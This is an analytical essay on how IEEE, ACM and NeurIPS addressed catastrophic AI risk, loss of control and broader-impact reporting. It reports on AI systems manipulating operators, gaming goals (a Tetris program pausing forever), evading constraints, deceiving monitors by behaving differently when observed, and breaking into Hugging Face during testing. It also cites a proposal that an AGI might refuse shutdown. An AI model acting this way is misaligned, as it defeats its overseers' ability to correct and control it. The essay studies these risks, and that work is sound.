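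The chapter proposed a rule of thumb that dangerous systems should be "safe by design", meaning that they shouldn't need extra precautions if everything goes to plan. A system that would manipulate its operators if it could is not safe by design. Monitors, restrictions and sealed test environments are still useful, but only as a backup.

The analogy with C supports early attention to safety better than it supports any particular choice. C's designers could have chosen a known alternative with known drawbacks, whereas AI developers in 2016 had no proven method for building systems that people could easily align.

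The committee placed AI methods on a scale from brute-force search, which it compared to the natural selection that produced the brain, to perfectly rational and understandable systems. It expected real AI to fall in between, as a mixture of human design and trial and error, and counted gradient descent as a trial-and-error method. Gradient descent adjusts a neural network's internal numbers in many small steps, each of which slightly reduces the network's errors. Today's leading language models get most of their abilities this way, so on the committee's scale they are closer to the brain than a hand-written program is. The industry chose the method because it worked, and developers now have to do much of the alignment afterwards, which the committee had hoped they could avoid.

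### What commenters thought of the chapter

IEEE posted the comments it received on the second draft, changing only their fonts and spacing. The comments don't represent the engineering profession. Of the 73 submissions IEEE listed, 16 came from groups of engineering students at the University of Virginia. Those 16 have a similar format, which suggests a class assignment. At least two people submitted twice.

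Of the first 21 submissions listed, two comment on pages of the AGI chapter and three others discuss AGI or superintelligence. None of these five dismisses the subject as far-fetched, but this is weak evidence of agreement, because a reader who thought superintelligence was fantasy could skip the chapter. Karen Rivoire, a human resources executive, came closest to complaining. She criticised the guide's approach to imagery rather than this chapter, and wanted to stop images of robots taking over because she thought fear-mongering didn't work. Most of the other submissions concerned subjects such as personal data, human rights and building social norms into machines.

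Emil Vlad, a professional engineer, made the most damaging objection. He agreed with the recommendation on safe design in theory, but said companies often fail to follow such advice even for the automated systems they already make. He blamed managers more than engineers, because managers respond to deadlines, costs and competition. He proposed making companies pay for the accidents, health problems and environmental damage that they can now leave to others. He also asked how engineers would build in more general ethical values if they cannot build basic safety into today's systems.

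Vlad's objection applies to most of the chapter, which asks researchers and their employers to be careful voluntarily. But his remedy would be hard to apply to the worst cases. No company could pay for a catastrophe that affects everyone the way it can pay for a factory accident, and there might be nobody left to sue it. Rules that apply before an accident, such as mandatory inspections, would fit such risks better.

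Ross Nippoldt, who tested software at Thomson Reuters, raised a similar problem with the whole guide. He listed industries that had failed to regulate themselves, including banking, pharmaceuticals and tobacco. He asked IEEE to recommend unbiased third-party checks, which the AGI committee's internal review boards would not have provided.

The Faith and Science Forum, a group in Ontario, thought the guide didn't go far enough. It proposed that every AI system have a core of software that nobody can change, so that neither the system nor an outsider could delete its basic moral rules. It also asked for a reliable way to shut systems down, and for an international organisation, perhaps under the United Nations, to study and regulate AI in time to prevent catastrophe. Such an organisation would address Nippoldt's and Vlad's worry about voluntary restraint. The unchangeable core is less promising,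 because nobody could correct the rules if they turned out to be wrong. A neural network's behaviour also depends on what it learned in training, so a protected core could leave most of that behaviour unprotected.

Another commenter, who signed as Nirizujafo, wanted IEEE to write a one-sentence statement of purpose for a future AGI to read. The AGI would serve human happiness by carrying out people's requests, and would reject any that violated its purpose or its ethics. It could refuse an order to shut down if it judged the order unethical, so it would lack the corrigibility the committee had asked for.

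Nathan Obrien criticised the promise in the guide's subtitle to prioritise human well-being. He repeated Bostrom's warning that a superintelligence told to make people happy might put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. He also described a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game forever when it was about to lose. Both examples illustrate well how a system can meet its stated goal in a way its designers did not intend. But Obrien's proposed replacement, a vision for "good and aligned" AI, is no more precise than the original subtitle.

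ARTICLE 19 also objected to well-being as a goal. It argued that governments can pursue indicators of well-being at the expense of human rights, as when they put economic growth ahead of protecting people, and it feared that officials would use the goal as an excuse to do so. A more accurate measure of well-being would help with this problem and with Obrien's concern that a machine would take the goal too literally. IEEE kept the goal anyway, and in 2019 made increased human well-being a primary criterion of success for AI.

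Marc Böhlen, a professor of media study at the University at Buffalo, suggested using current systems to prepare for AGI. He proposed a public database of AI failures that would record what went wrong in each case, who noticed, how people responded and what losses resulted. His suggested first entry was the fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla using its driver-assistance system, which he attributed to inflated advertising, a driver who ignored warnings and a known limitation of the car's camera. Engineers could learn from such a database regardless of their views on superintelligence, but they would learn less about dangers that appear only in systems more capable than any yet built, such as a system hiding its intentions from its operators.

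### Which ideas became standards

IEEE had always intended some of the guide's contents to become standards, and it had already approved three projects in its P7000 series when the first version appeared. P7000 set out a process for dealing with ethical concerns while designing a system, P7001 covered the transparency of autonomous systems, and P7002 covered data privacy. IEEE has since published all three as standards. Comments on the second draft also mention projects on the data of children and students (P7004) and of employees (P7005).

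None of these projects is about AGI or superintelligence, but the series overlaps with some of the committee's technical goals. The standard on transparency addresses how to understand what a system is doing, and a later one, IEEE 7009, covers fail-safe design. Standards are easier to write for problems that already occur in products, because their writers need existing practice to describe and a way to test compliance. A test for corrigibility would have to establish how a system will behave when it can outwit the testers, and nobody in 2016 knew how to do that.

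Partly because of this difference, privacy, which started as a chapter in the guide, also got a standard that companies could adopt, while superintelligence got only a chapter, which IEEE later left out.

### The chapter's absence from the 2019 edition

The first full edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* has eleven chapters, and none is on AGI or superintelligence. In the acknowledgements, IEEE thanked Bourgon and Mallah for their leadership and said it could not include their committee's chapter "for timing reasons". It gave the same reason for leaving out the chapters on autonomous weapons and on extended reality, which includes virtual worlds. All three might appear later in the guide or another IEEE publication, once reviewed and accepted.

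This explanation is not a rejection of the chapter, but it leaves unclear why these three were late when eleven others were ready. The chapter on virtual worlds was hardly a warning about catastrophe, so its omission is slight evidence against the idea that IEEE was avoiding alarming subjects. But weapons and superintelligence were the two subjects in the 2016 draft most closely tied to large-scale harm, and the finished guide had no chapter on either.

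The edition's executive summary gives little sign that their contents had moved elsewhere. It mentions warnings about privacy, discrimination, lost skills, economic damage, the security of critical infrastructure and possible long-term harm to society's well-being. It also recommends that governments and companies decide which decisions people should never delegate to machines, and keep effective human control over those decisions. This rule is about where to use AI, whereas the committee had worried about systems that might resist control after people decided to use them. One of the eight general principles is that developers should guard against all potential misuses and risks of AI systems in operation. That is broad enough to include a system that pursues the wrong goal by itself, but the principle doesn't name this danger.

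The earlier drafts of Ethically Aligned Design show that IEEE's volunteers considered superintelligence and thought it worth a chapter. The committee wrote seven pages on it, and IEEE twice asked the public for comments. Someone who had only the 2019 edition, which has no such chapter, could easily miss this. Nobody can check the Asilomar principles in the same way, because the organisers' account leaves out the versions that participants rejected.

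## ACM's code of ethics and its policy statements on AI

ACM adopted its current code of ethics in June 2018. The first public draft gave no special attention to systems that learn, but the final code calls for "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning. IEEE, by contrast, dropped the chapter on superintelligence before publishing *Ethically Aligned Design* nine months later. ACM's code doesn't mention superintelligence or loss of human control. Loss of control appeared later in publications by ACM committees that advise governments, most plainly in a European policy brief of October 2025.

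### The revision of 2016 to 2018

The previous code, ACM (1992), listed 24 "imperatives" for members. In the years before 2016, many of the questions sent to the society's Committee on Professional Ethics were about AI, machine learning and robotics, according to *Making a Positive Impact*, which introduced the revision in the society's magazine, *Communications of the ACM*. By then, computers ran pacemakers and insulin pumps, and programs helped decide who got a heart transplant. The ACM Council, which governs the society, asked the committee to update the code.

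The committee formed a task force of 26 people under Don Gotterbarn, a professor emeritus at East Tennessee State University. It looked for experts on codes of ethics, computers in society, public policy, law and philosophy. Horvitz, Russell and Rossi, whose names recur across the AAAI, Asilomar and IEEE documents, weren't on the task force. The code is therefore more independent of those documents than they are of one another, although the task force's members could read them.

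The task force published a first draft in December 2016, a second in 2017, and a third that was open for comment until 10 February 2018. It took comments by email and on a discussion site, and held focus groups and workshops at conferences on computer ethics and computing education. Members could also fill in a survey about each principle in the third draft. Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* put ACM's membership at nearly 100,000. The Council adopted the final text on 22 June 2018, and ACM (2018) announced it on 17 July.

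### How the clause on machine learning changed

Principle 2.5 concerns evaluating computer systems and their risks. Its wording changed with each version.

| Version | Systems that need "extraordinary care" | If the risks are hard to predict | Reporting danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 | None | No instruction | "Must" |
| Draft 2 | "Self-changing systems" | Reassess often as the system develops, or don't deploy it | "Should" |
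| Draft 3 | "Self-changing systems" | Reassess often as the system "evolves in use", or don't deploy it | "Should" |
| Final code | "Machine learning systems" | As in Draft 3 | "Must" |

The task force had not intended to name any technology in the code. It presented the second draft in Communications of the ACM, where it reported requests for explicit principles on AI and cyber security and explained why it had refused them. It said that the code was for everyone in computing and that the duties of AI developers followed from its general principles. For example, principle 2.5 already implied that people working in AI should analyse the possible effects of "self-mutating code". The task force also said that ACM could revise supporting materials much more easily than the code itself.

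Some readers of the second draft still objected that it neglected systems that learn. The task force agreed in *ACM Code of Ethics*, the Communications of the ACM article that introduced the third draft, but again preferred general language that would also cover later inventions. The earlier drafts had already required full disclosure of a system's limitations and problems, and the task force now added explicit language on transparency, partly because of technologies that even their developers don't understand. The code did not mention machine learning by name until its final version.

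The change from "self-changing" to "machine learning" made the clause apply to many more products. For example, a face recognition program that its developers trained and then froze before selling is a machine learning system, but it never changes itself. The change also removed the phrase that came closest to I. J. Good's self-improving machine and to the Asilomar principle on recursive self-improvement. Such a machine would almost certainly use machine learning, so the code still covers it, but readers are now less likely to think of it.

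The second sentence of the clause didn't change to match. A frozen model does not literally evolve in use, but its risks can still grow if customers connect it to a bank account or discover a new way of prompting it. Reading "evolves" to include such changes better fits the clause's purpose.

### Harm, unpredictable risks and infrastructure

Under principle 1.2, computing professionals should avoid harm. The final code (ACM, 2018) defines harm as "negative consequences, especially when those consequences are significant and unjust". Its examples include injury, disclosure of information, and damage to property, reputation and the environment. The second draft had listed unjustified death, but the third replaced it with physical or mental injury. None of the final examples involves harm on the scale of a society, but the list is explicitly incomplete, and a catastrophe would clearly count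 as harm.

The principle also requires people who cause unintended harm to undo or reduce it as far as possible. This requirement is useful after a database leak or a faulty update but offers little after an irreversible catastrophe. Protection against such a catastrophe depends on the principle's other requirement, to think carefully beforehand about everyone a decision might affect.

Principle 2.5 has a similar limitation. It requires developers either to reassess the system frequently or not to deploy it. Reassessment works well if problems start small and developers can correct them in time, as when a program that screens job applicants gradually becomes less accurate. It would work badly for a system that behaves well until it has a chance to do serious damage, because every earlier review would be reassuring.

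Principle 3.7, which was new in the first draft, is about taking special care with systems that become part of society's infrastructure, such as those that run hospitals, transport or government services. The leaders responsible should monitor how much society depends on the system, and their duties may change as it spreads. If no proper standard of care exists, computing professionals have to make sure that someone develops one. In the first two drafts, the wording was only that there "may be" such a duty. In 2018 there was no accepted standard for testing whether an AI model could help someone attack a power grid. Under the final wording, the developers of a widely used model would have had to help create one.

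However, principle 3.7 applies once a system is adopted, and the choice in 2.5 arises at deployment. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while the company was still testing them. A developer who read only these two clauses might conclude that the hard decisions come at release. The duty to avoid harm also applies to experiments, but the code gives no specific advice on containing a system during a test.

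### A case: releasing an untested model

ACM's code of ethics warns against using it as an algorithm that produces answers. The booklet recommends a method called CARE (consider, analyse, review and evaluate) and applies it to fictional cases. The method can also be applied to a problem that AI companies now face.

Suppose a company has trained a language model and wants to release it on Monday. Nobody has tested whether it can find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks, and the tests would take three weeks. A manager asks an engineer to approve the release.

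The engineer first considers who might be affected. Under principle 1.1, everyone has a stake in computing, so this includes patients at a hospital whose network a criminal might attack with the model's help. It also includes customers who would benefit from the model and colleagues whose jobs may depend on it. The engineer should find out what the company's previous model could do and whether the company could withdraw this one later.

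The next step is to analyse which principles apply. The company cannot reliably predict a risk it has not looked for, so under principle 2.5 it should either reassess the risk frequently or hold the model back. The manager might choose the first option and promise weekly reviews after the release. The engineer could answer that the company cannot reassess a risk it has never assessed. If customers reach the model through the company's servers, the company can switch it off when a review finds something alarming, but if anyone can download the model, copies will stay in use whatever later reviews find. Principle 1.3 requires openness about a system's capabilities, limitations and potential problems, so the engineer could not honestly describe the model as safe.

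Some of the possible actions fall between release and refusal. In a similar case in the booklet, a fictional researcher named Quinn wants to publish a tool that links anonymised genetic, medical and social media records. The booklet suggests releasing the code only on request and on restricted terms, and warns that the ethics board that approved the study may lack the technical knowledge to see the danger. The engineer could likewise propose giving the model to a few outside testers first.

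If the manager insists on Monday, the engineer also has a duty under Principle 2.5, which says that issues that might result in major risk "must be reported to appropriate parties". The final code rarely uses "must", and its advice against deployment uses only "should". Principle 2.6 leaves the decision whether to do the work to the engineer's own ethical judgement. If the company's leaders ignore the report, whistleblowing may be necessary under Principle 1.2, but only after a careful assessment, because mistaken reports also do harm. Principle 1.7 lets the engineer disclose confidential evidence that someone has broken the code, but only to appropriate authorities, which suggests going to a regulator before a newspaper.

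Finally, the engineer evaluates whether the decision would make a good precedent. Testing before release would, and the code supports it fairly clearly. The code is much less helpful for deciding what to do with the results. If the tests show that the model finds weaknesses slightly faster than a skilled person, the company still has to decide how much danger is acceptable. The code sets no threshold, so two conscientious engineers could follow it and disagree.

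### Complaints and sanctions

The 1992 code had one penalty, expulsion. The task force wanted milder ones as well, and kept the detailed procedure out of the code because it applies only to ACM's members and events. The enforcement policy that ACM had in place in August 2022 worked as follows:

1. Someone files a complaint against a member, normally within 180 days of the alleged violation.
2. The chair of the ethics committee decides whether the policy covers the complaint, and may offer the member a way to put things right.
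3. ACM staff or committee members may interview people and examine documents. They try to finish within six months.
4. The chair decides whether the member broke the code and recommends a penalty.
5. A member who disagrees gets a private hearing before the Council, or before three of its members if ACM offers this and the member accepts.
6. The Council decides whether a violation is more likely than not, and what the sanction should be. Each decision needs the votes of three quarters of all Council members.

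The possible sanctions were a letter of admonishment, counselling, community service, a ban from conferences, volunteering or publishing, suspension, and expulsion. A three-quarters vote of the council, which had 17 members in 2018, required 13 votes. The president heard appeals and so couldn't vote. Appeals now go to a separate committee and must include new material or substantive information that might change the decision.

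People rarely use the procedure. ACM's disclosure committee reported in Communications of the ACM in 2023 that ACM had received about 5 to 10 complaints a year under the code since 2018, of which 2 to 5 were within scope and had enough evidence to investigate. A committee on ethics and plagiarism handled most of the roughly 100 complaints a year that ACM received about publications. The small number of cases under the code, in an organisation of nearly 100,000 members, may mean that members behave well, or that few people think of complaining to ACM about their colleagues.

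ACM keeps most complaint proceedings confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has ever complained about a dangerous AI system. Its disclosure committee proposed telling affected communities more about serious cases. A law firm warned ACM that this would carry a significant risk of defamation claims. The committee also acknowledged that publicity can follow people long after they have changed their behaviour.

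The engineer in the example would gain little from filing a complaint. If the manager isn't a member, ACM has no jurisdiction. If the manager is, ACM may still decline a case in which another organisation has a more substantial interest, or one already before a court or a government investigator. A dispute about a company's product would often meet one of these conditions. Even a successful complaint would at most expel the manager from ACM, and the manager could still release the model. The code would help the engineer mainly as a published professional standard to cite when refusing.

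### Codes that descend from ACM's

AAAI and ICLR modeled their codes of ethics on ACM's, and ECML PKDD modeled its own on ICLR's. ICLR's principles on contributing to society, avoiding harm, fairness, privacy and confidentiality closely follow the first section of ACM's code, which covers general ethics. None of ICLR's headings corresponds to 2.5, from ACM's section on professional work, or 3.7, from its section on leadership.

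ICLR left out the parts of ACM's code most relevant to catastrophic risk, although many of the people who build the most capable models publish there. The omission makes sense for a conference, which judges papers and doesn't deploy systems. But a researcher who knows only ICLR's version would find a general duty to avoid harm and nothing specific about systems whose risks are unpredictable.

Separately from the code, a group of ACM members proposed in 2018 that reviewers ask authors to discuss the negative effects of their work. NeurIPS began requiring authors to do so in 2020.

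### What critics wanted and how ACM replied

Commenters most often asked for more precise language. Many who responded to the first draft wanted exact definitions of "harm" and "public good", and some readers of the second draft thought "the public good" was too vague to mean anything. The task force answered that social values change, and that professionals should be able to reason about such terms themselves. It also argued that a code for a global audience has to use broad words, and that people share a sense of good even when they disagree about particular cases.

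This reply is stronger for catastrophic risk than for many nearer problems. People disagree about what counts as fair treatment of job applicants, but hardly anyone disputes that a disaster killing millions would be contrary to the public good. The disagreement is over how likely such a disaster is. The code requires professionals to report issues that "might result in major risk", and two professionals could differ over which issues those are even if the code defined harm more clearly.

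Others thought principle 1.2 would condemn anyone who worked for the military or the police, since some military and police systems are meant to cause harm. The task force changed the text so that people who build harm into a system on purpose must ensure that it is ethically justified, and minimise harm in any case. The code therefore does not ban autonomous weapons, which Asilomar's signatories and several AAAI members had singled out, and a developer who considers a weapon justified can build it without breaking the code.

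Some commenters worried about the choice between "must" and "should". The third draft used "should" 76 times and "must" three times. The task force defended this by arguing that duties can conflict. If a person must keep a secret and must also report a danger, any action breaks the code, even the right one. With "should", the person can explain why one duty gave way to the other. The argument is sound for duties that conflict, but it is less convincing for the duty to take extraordinary care over machine learning, because that duty could conflict with a deadline but would seldom conflict with another principle.

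A few people wanted a code short enough for a business card, but the task force declined because it intended people to use the text while working through a problem. Xconomy noted that the code was more detailed than IEEE's but didn't directly address some of the hardest questions of the day, such as what a company should do when people spread false news on its platform. Gotterbarn pointed to the code's general principles. It is unclear whether professionals use them, and an experiment published later in 2018 found that telling developers to consider the code had no observable effect.

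### Policy statements from 2017 to 2023

ACM also addresses AI through its policy committees, which write for legislators. ACM counts a policy statement as its official position only if the Council or the Executive Committee adopts it. It attributes its European committee's other papers to that committee. Members don't vote on either kind of text, so neither shows what computing professionals in general believe.

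ACM's US policy committee issued seven principles for algorithmic transparency and accountability in January 2017, and its European counterpart joined it that May. The committees were worried about biased and unexplained decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job. They asked for awareness of bias, a way for people to challenge decisions, accountability, explanation, records of where training data came from, auditing and testing. An institution would be responsible for its algorithms' decisions even if it couldn't explain them. Participants at the Asilomar meeting, also in January 2017, agreed on a principle about catastrophic and existential risks, but ACM's seven principles didn't include one.

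In October 2022 ACM's Technology Policy Council, which coordinates its regional committees, replaced the seven principles with nine that the US and European committees had written together. The new ones covered an organisation's competence and authority to use an algorithm, minimising harm, security and privacy, system maintenance, and environmental damage. The principles were still mainly about organisations using software to make decisions about people. A duty to minimise harm could extend to a catastrophe, as in the code, but the statement had no separate category for catastrophes.

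ChatGPT appeared a month later, and in June 2023 the council published its next principles, on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Some were adapted from earlier principles. Four were specific to the technology and dealt with limits on its use, ownership, control of personal data, and correcting errors. The first of these four was the strictest principle an ACM policy body had yet proposed for AI. Under it, a high-risk system should operate only with adequate safeguards, including human oversight, and a clear consensus among those concerned that its benefits substantially outweigh its harms. The council also suggested ranking systems by risk and treating some at the top as unacceptable.

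This would put the burden of proof on developers, whereas the 2018 code lets them deploy an unpredictable system and keep reassessing it. Consensus is hard to reach, since one group with a strong objection could prevent it. The principle also relies on a human overseer, who can stop a system that makes slow and visible mistakes but might not notice one that hides what it is doing.

That September the council published a TechBrief on generative AI by David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute, and Francesca Rossi. ACM describes TechBriefs as short technical bulletins meant mainly to inform, not to advocate particular policies, but this one called for action. Leslie and Rossi wrote that the rapid commercialisation of generative AI posed large-scale risks to individuals, society and the planet, and that countries needed to respond quickly and together. Large-scale harm was now a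 main theme of an ACM text on AI. The following year Rossi appointed AAAI's second panel, so she contributed to both societies' growing attention to such risks.

### Loss of control and the European brief of 2025

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", meaning risk that could spread widely through society. The European Commission arranged for a code of practice to spell out how companies could comply. ACM's Europe Technology Policy Committee submitted its advice in November 2024 in *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey*.

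The finished code of practice lists loss of control as one of the systemic risks companies must assess. ACM's *Impact of ETPC Recommendations on the EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says the code incorporated several of the committee's recommendations. This is ACM's own account of its influence, and many other groups also advised the Commission. But it suggests that by advising on a code like this, a professional society can affect companies that would ignore its own code of ethics, since a company that departs from the code of practice has to show regulators that it complies with the law in some other way.

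In October 2025, the Europe committee published its own paper on large-scale risk, *Systemic Risks Associated with Agentic AI*. Bellogín, Giudici and colleagues (2025) warn that AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little or no human oversight, can "operate beyond meaningful human control". An agent may take dangerous shortcuts, get around its constraints or act deceptively if developers specify its objective badly. Conitzer and Russell had made a similar argument about objectives in AAAI's report seven months earlier, but Bellogín and colleagues apply it to a type of product already on sale.

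The brief covers loss of control along with other dangers, including job losses, concentrated markets, cyberattacks, disinformation, environmental costs and people's emotional dependence on artificial companions. Gerhard Schimpf, one of its seven authors, gave loss of control more prominence in ACM's *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025). He recalled that 15 years earlier people would have dismissed AI that could escape human control as science fiction, and said that both the technology and its risks were now real. AAAI's first panel had published almost the same dismissal in 2009.

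The brief's main proposal is to replace one-off approval with continuous oversight. Jun Pang, a co-author, explained the reasoning in the University of Luxembourg's *Agentic AI* (2026). European law treats AI like other software, as predictable enough for officials to assess before it goes on sale. But an agent may adapt, meet other agents or act in ways nobody anticipated when it was assessed, so a favourable assessment is soon of little use to regulators. An assistant approved as a calendar tool might later start renewing its owner's official documents unprompted. The brief calls on lawmakers to amend the AI Act and require controls that work while a system is running.

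ACM's 2018 code already called on individual professionals to reassess unpredictable systems as they evolve. The brief would make a similar duty legally binding, which addresses a weakness of the code, since the strongest penalty for violating it is expulsion from ACM. Continuous monitoring would catch an agent that drifts gradually into bad decisions. But like the reassessment in the code, it could miss an agent capable of deception, which the brief warns about, because such an agent might behave differently when it detects the monitor. Regulators would also need access to a great deal of information about what agents are doing for their users, which would somewhat reduce those users' privacy.

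According to the University of Luxembourg, the committee presents the brief as a starting point for debate. ACM followed it in 2026 with a TechBrief on agentic AI.

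## What authors wrote in NeurIPS broader impact statements

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of the work's possible benefits and harms to society. Most statements were a short paragraph. Authors often mentioned privacy, bias and robustness, but there is no good count of how many raised catastrophic risk. NeurIPS replaced the requirement with a checklist in 2021.

### The proposal of 2018

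The idea for broader impact statements came from the Future of Computing Academy, an ACM group that first met in June 2017. In March 2018, twelve researchers posted an essay on its website, also available as *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021). They argued that computer scientists routinely describe the benefits of their work and leave out the harms, as if medical researchers reported what a treatment cures but never its side effects. The first harms they listed were lost privacy, threats to democracy and lost jobs.

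Hecht and colleagues proposed that reviewers insist that every paper and grant proposal discuss all reasonable effects on society, good and bad, and back up its claims. Authors and reviewers wouldn't usually have to agree on whether the work did more good than harm. Hecht and colleagues encouraged reviewers to start with the next paper they received, where their field allowed it, without waiting for a conference to change its rules.

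To limit what counted as "reasonable" in the early years, they suggested that authors address a harm if it was relevant to their paper and had received significant media coverage. This test is easy to apply, but it makes what authors discuss depend on what journalists cover. Some AI authors would have had to discuss superintelligence, because newspapers had been writing about it for years, but they would not have had to discuss a new danger that only specialists understood.

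Hecht and colleagues thought conferences should still publish papers whose harms outweighed their benefits. But they wanted habitually choosing harmful projects to count against a researcher seeking a job or promotion, as plagiarism does. In Quartz's *Computer scientists will enforce rules for AI ethics*, Hecht predicted that repeatedly having to disclose harms would affect what people chose to work on.

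### The rule of 2020

NeurIPS adopted a milder version two years later. Its *Call For Papers* (2020) required authors to include "a statement of the potential broader impact of their work", covering ethical aspects and future consequences for society, both positive and negative. The statement didn't count towards the eight-page limit. Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, said that NeurIPS would publish the statements with the papers, according to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts*.

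NeurIPS (2020) explained in an FAQ for authors that every submission needed the section, but that some authors could use it to say that a discussion was not applicable. This exemption covered work that was very theoretical, or so general that the authors foresaw no particular application. NeurIPS supplied the sentence "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence" for theoretical papers. Like ICML's exemption for general-purpose methods, this one covered much of the research that bears on catastrophic risk.

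NeurIPS would not reject a paper solely over its impact section, though reviewers had to check whether authors had addressed broader impact adequately. A separate clause in the call for papers allowed rejection on ethical grounds regardless of scientific quality, for example if the work's main purpose was to cause harm or injury. A paper could therefore be rejected as unethical even if its impact statement was careful.

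For papers likely to affect society, NeurIPS suggested that authors describe the possible benefits, the possible harms, and then what might happen if the system failed. The discussion of failure would have been a natural place to address loss of control.

### How much authors wrote

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the published proceedings. It leaves out the papers NeurIPS did not accept, about four in five submissions. The average statement had 169 words, or about seven sentences. The median was lower, at 138 words, because a few very long statements raised the average. The shortest statements were just "Not applicable", and the longest had 4,337 words.

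Ashurst and colleagues also estimated how many authors had in effect opted out. They assumed that anyone who wrote more than 60 words had made an attempt, and read the 361 shorter statements. They classed 185 of these as opt-outs, or 10% of all papers, though 45 of the 185 were ambiguous. They did not count another 29 ambiguous statements, or those that were brief but relevant. Counting all the ambiguous statements as opt-outs would raise the share to 11%, and counting none would lower it to 7%, so the result doesn't depend much on the coders' judgement. The 60-word cut-off is a bigger weakness, since an author can easily write 100 words explaining why a paper has no effect on society.

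The subject of a paper made a large difference.

| Subject area | Opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 10% | 169 |
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |

Three quarters of the theory papers included some kind of statement, although NeurIPS had said they could skip it. NeurIPS put AI safety under social aspects, along with fairness and privacy. The people who knew the arguments about catastrophic risk best may therefore have been among the most diligent about writing statements, but the whole category had only 77 papers.

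Opt-out rates varied less by employer, at 11% for papers by academics alone, 7% for papers by company researchers alone and 9% for papers by both. The company figure is based on only eight opt-outs. Statements averaged 182 words for papers whose authors all worked in the United States and 135 words for 97 papers from China. Ashurst and colleagues thought that attitudes to ethics might differ between the two countries, but also that long statements are harder to write for people who don't normally write in English.

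A few institutions produced a large share of the papers, with Google researchers contributing to 13%. About a third of the papers had both academic and company authors, so if a big employer discouraged its researchers from writing about a subject, it would also affect many papers with academic coauthors.

### Which effects authors raised

Ashurst and colleagues counted the words authors used most. Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of 300 statements and sorted what they found into themes. The themes covered whether authors described consequences as good or bad, how specific and certain the authors were, which areas the consequences affected, and what the authors recommended. Reading the statements can identify topics that a word count misses, since an author may describe people losing their livelihoods without using the word "labour". The table combines both sets of results as Ashurst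 and colleagues reported them.

| Issue | Share of the 300 statements | Word count in all 1,898 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | 24% | "biases" 334, "bias" 307, "fairness" 243 |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% | "robust" 309, "adversarial" 296, "robustness" 260 |
| Privacy | 19% | "privacy" 403 |
| Environment | 10% | Not reported |
| Interpretability (whether people can understand a system) | 10% | Not reported |
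| Jobs | 6% | Not reported |
| Safety | Not reported | "safety" 202 |
| Misuse | Not reported | "malicious" 113 |
| Catastrophic risk, including loss of control | Not reported | Not reported |

Ashurst and colleagues did not count how often authors raised catastrophic risk, loss of control or large-scale misuse, and none of these is among the issues they reported from the other study. The 113 uses of "malicious" give some idea of how often misuse came up. But the word could describe faking a photograph or attacking a power grid, so the count doesn't show the scale of harm authors had in mind.

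Ashurst and colleagues listed the 30 most frequent words that they thought related to effects on society. The rarest of these was "safety", with 202 uses. "Catastrophic" and "existential" are not on the list, so authors presumably used each of them fewer than 202 times, in at most about 11% of statements and possibly far fewer.

Ashurst and colleagues released their data, so anyone can search it for words such as "catastrophic", "control" and "safety", but someone would have to read each passage to tell what the word means there. Machine learning researchers often write about "catastrophic forgetting", which happens when a neural network loses old skills while learning new ones. "Control" may refer to steering a robot arm, and "safety" could be about a self-driving car or about superintelligence.

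Only 6% of the sample, or about 18 statements, dealt with jobs, although unemployment had been one of the main worries in the 2018 proposal. Authors may well have believed that automation would put people out of work and still not have mentioned it, because NeurIPS had asked about the impact of their own work, and no single paper automates an industry. Loss of control would also be an effect that thousands of papers produce together. If anyone counts the statements that mention it and finds few, that would be weak evidence that researchers weren't worried about it.

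Authors wrote more about benefits than about harms. Ashurst and colleagues found an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" per statement and 3.6 synonyms of "negative". About 20% of statements had no synonym of "negative", compared with 10% for "positive". They called this measure crude, since a statement can promise to help hospitals without using any of the counted words. Technical terms might also distort the count, because "false positive" describes an error. But Nanayakkara and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by reading the statements. Some authors in their sample ignored harms, denied that there were any or mentioned them only briefly.

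### An example: the GPT-3 statement

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a language model that preceded the one behind ChatGPT, had the longest statement and won one of the conference's best paper awards. According to Ashurst and colleagues, the statement discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on this analysis. The table shows how the categories from the two studies apply to those three subjects.

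| Category | The GPT-3 statement |
|---|---|
| Opted out | No, since it is far over 60 words |
| Good or bad effects | Its three main subjects are all possible harms |
| Bias | Yes, under fairness |
| Environment | Yes, under energy use |
| Privacy and jobs | Not among the three main subjects |
| Misuse | Yes, but none of the six reported issues matches it |
| Loss of control | Not among the three main subjects, and none of the six reported issues matches it |

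A tally of the six issues would count this statement under bias and the environment but leave out its section on misuse, which came closest to discussing large-scale harm. The tally would also be the same whether or not the statement discussed loss of control.

Leaving out loss of control was defensible in 2020, because GPT-3 could do little more than produce text when prompted. But authors were also supposed to consider future consequences. Companies later used newer language models to build systems that act on their own, and in 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

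The omission also doesn't show that GPT-3's authors had never thought about the danger. One of them, Dario Amodei, had co-written a well-known 2016 paper on how AI systems might cause harm that their designers didn't intend.

### Older rules of the same kind

*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) compares the NeurIPS rule with three earlier attempts in other fields to make researchers think about the consequences of their work.

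| Arrangement | Research covered | Effects considered | Good or bad effects | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS statement | All but very theoretical work | Later uses as well as direct effects | Both | After the research |
| University ethics boards | Research on people | Direct effects on participants | Both | Before the research |
| Some ACM conferences | Varies, often research on users or their data | Direct effects of the research | Both | After the research |
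| Research funders | All | Later uses as well as direct effects | Mainly good | Before the research |

NeurIPS required authors to predict distant effects, as grant applicants do, and to be frank about harms, as researchers are with an ethics board. These are the hardest parts of the two processes. Even ethics boards, whose task is much narrower, often reach different decisions about similar research.

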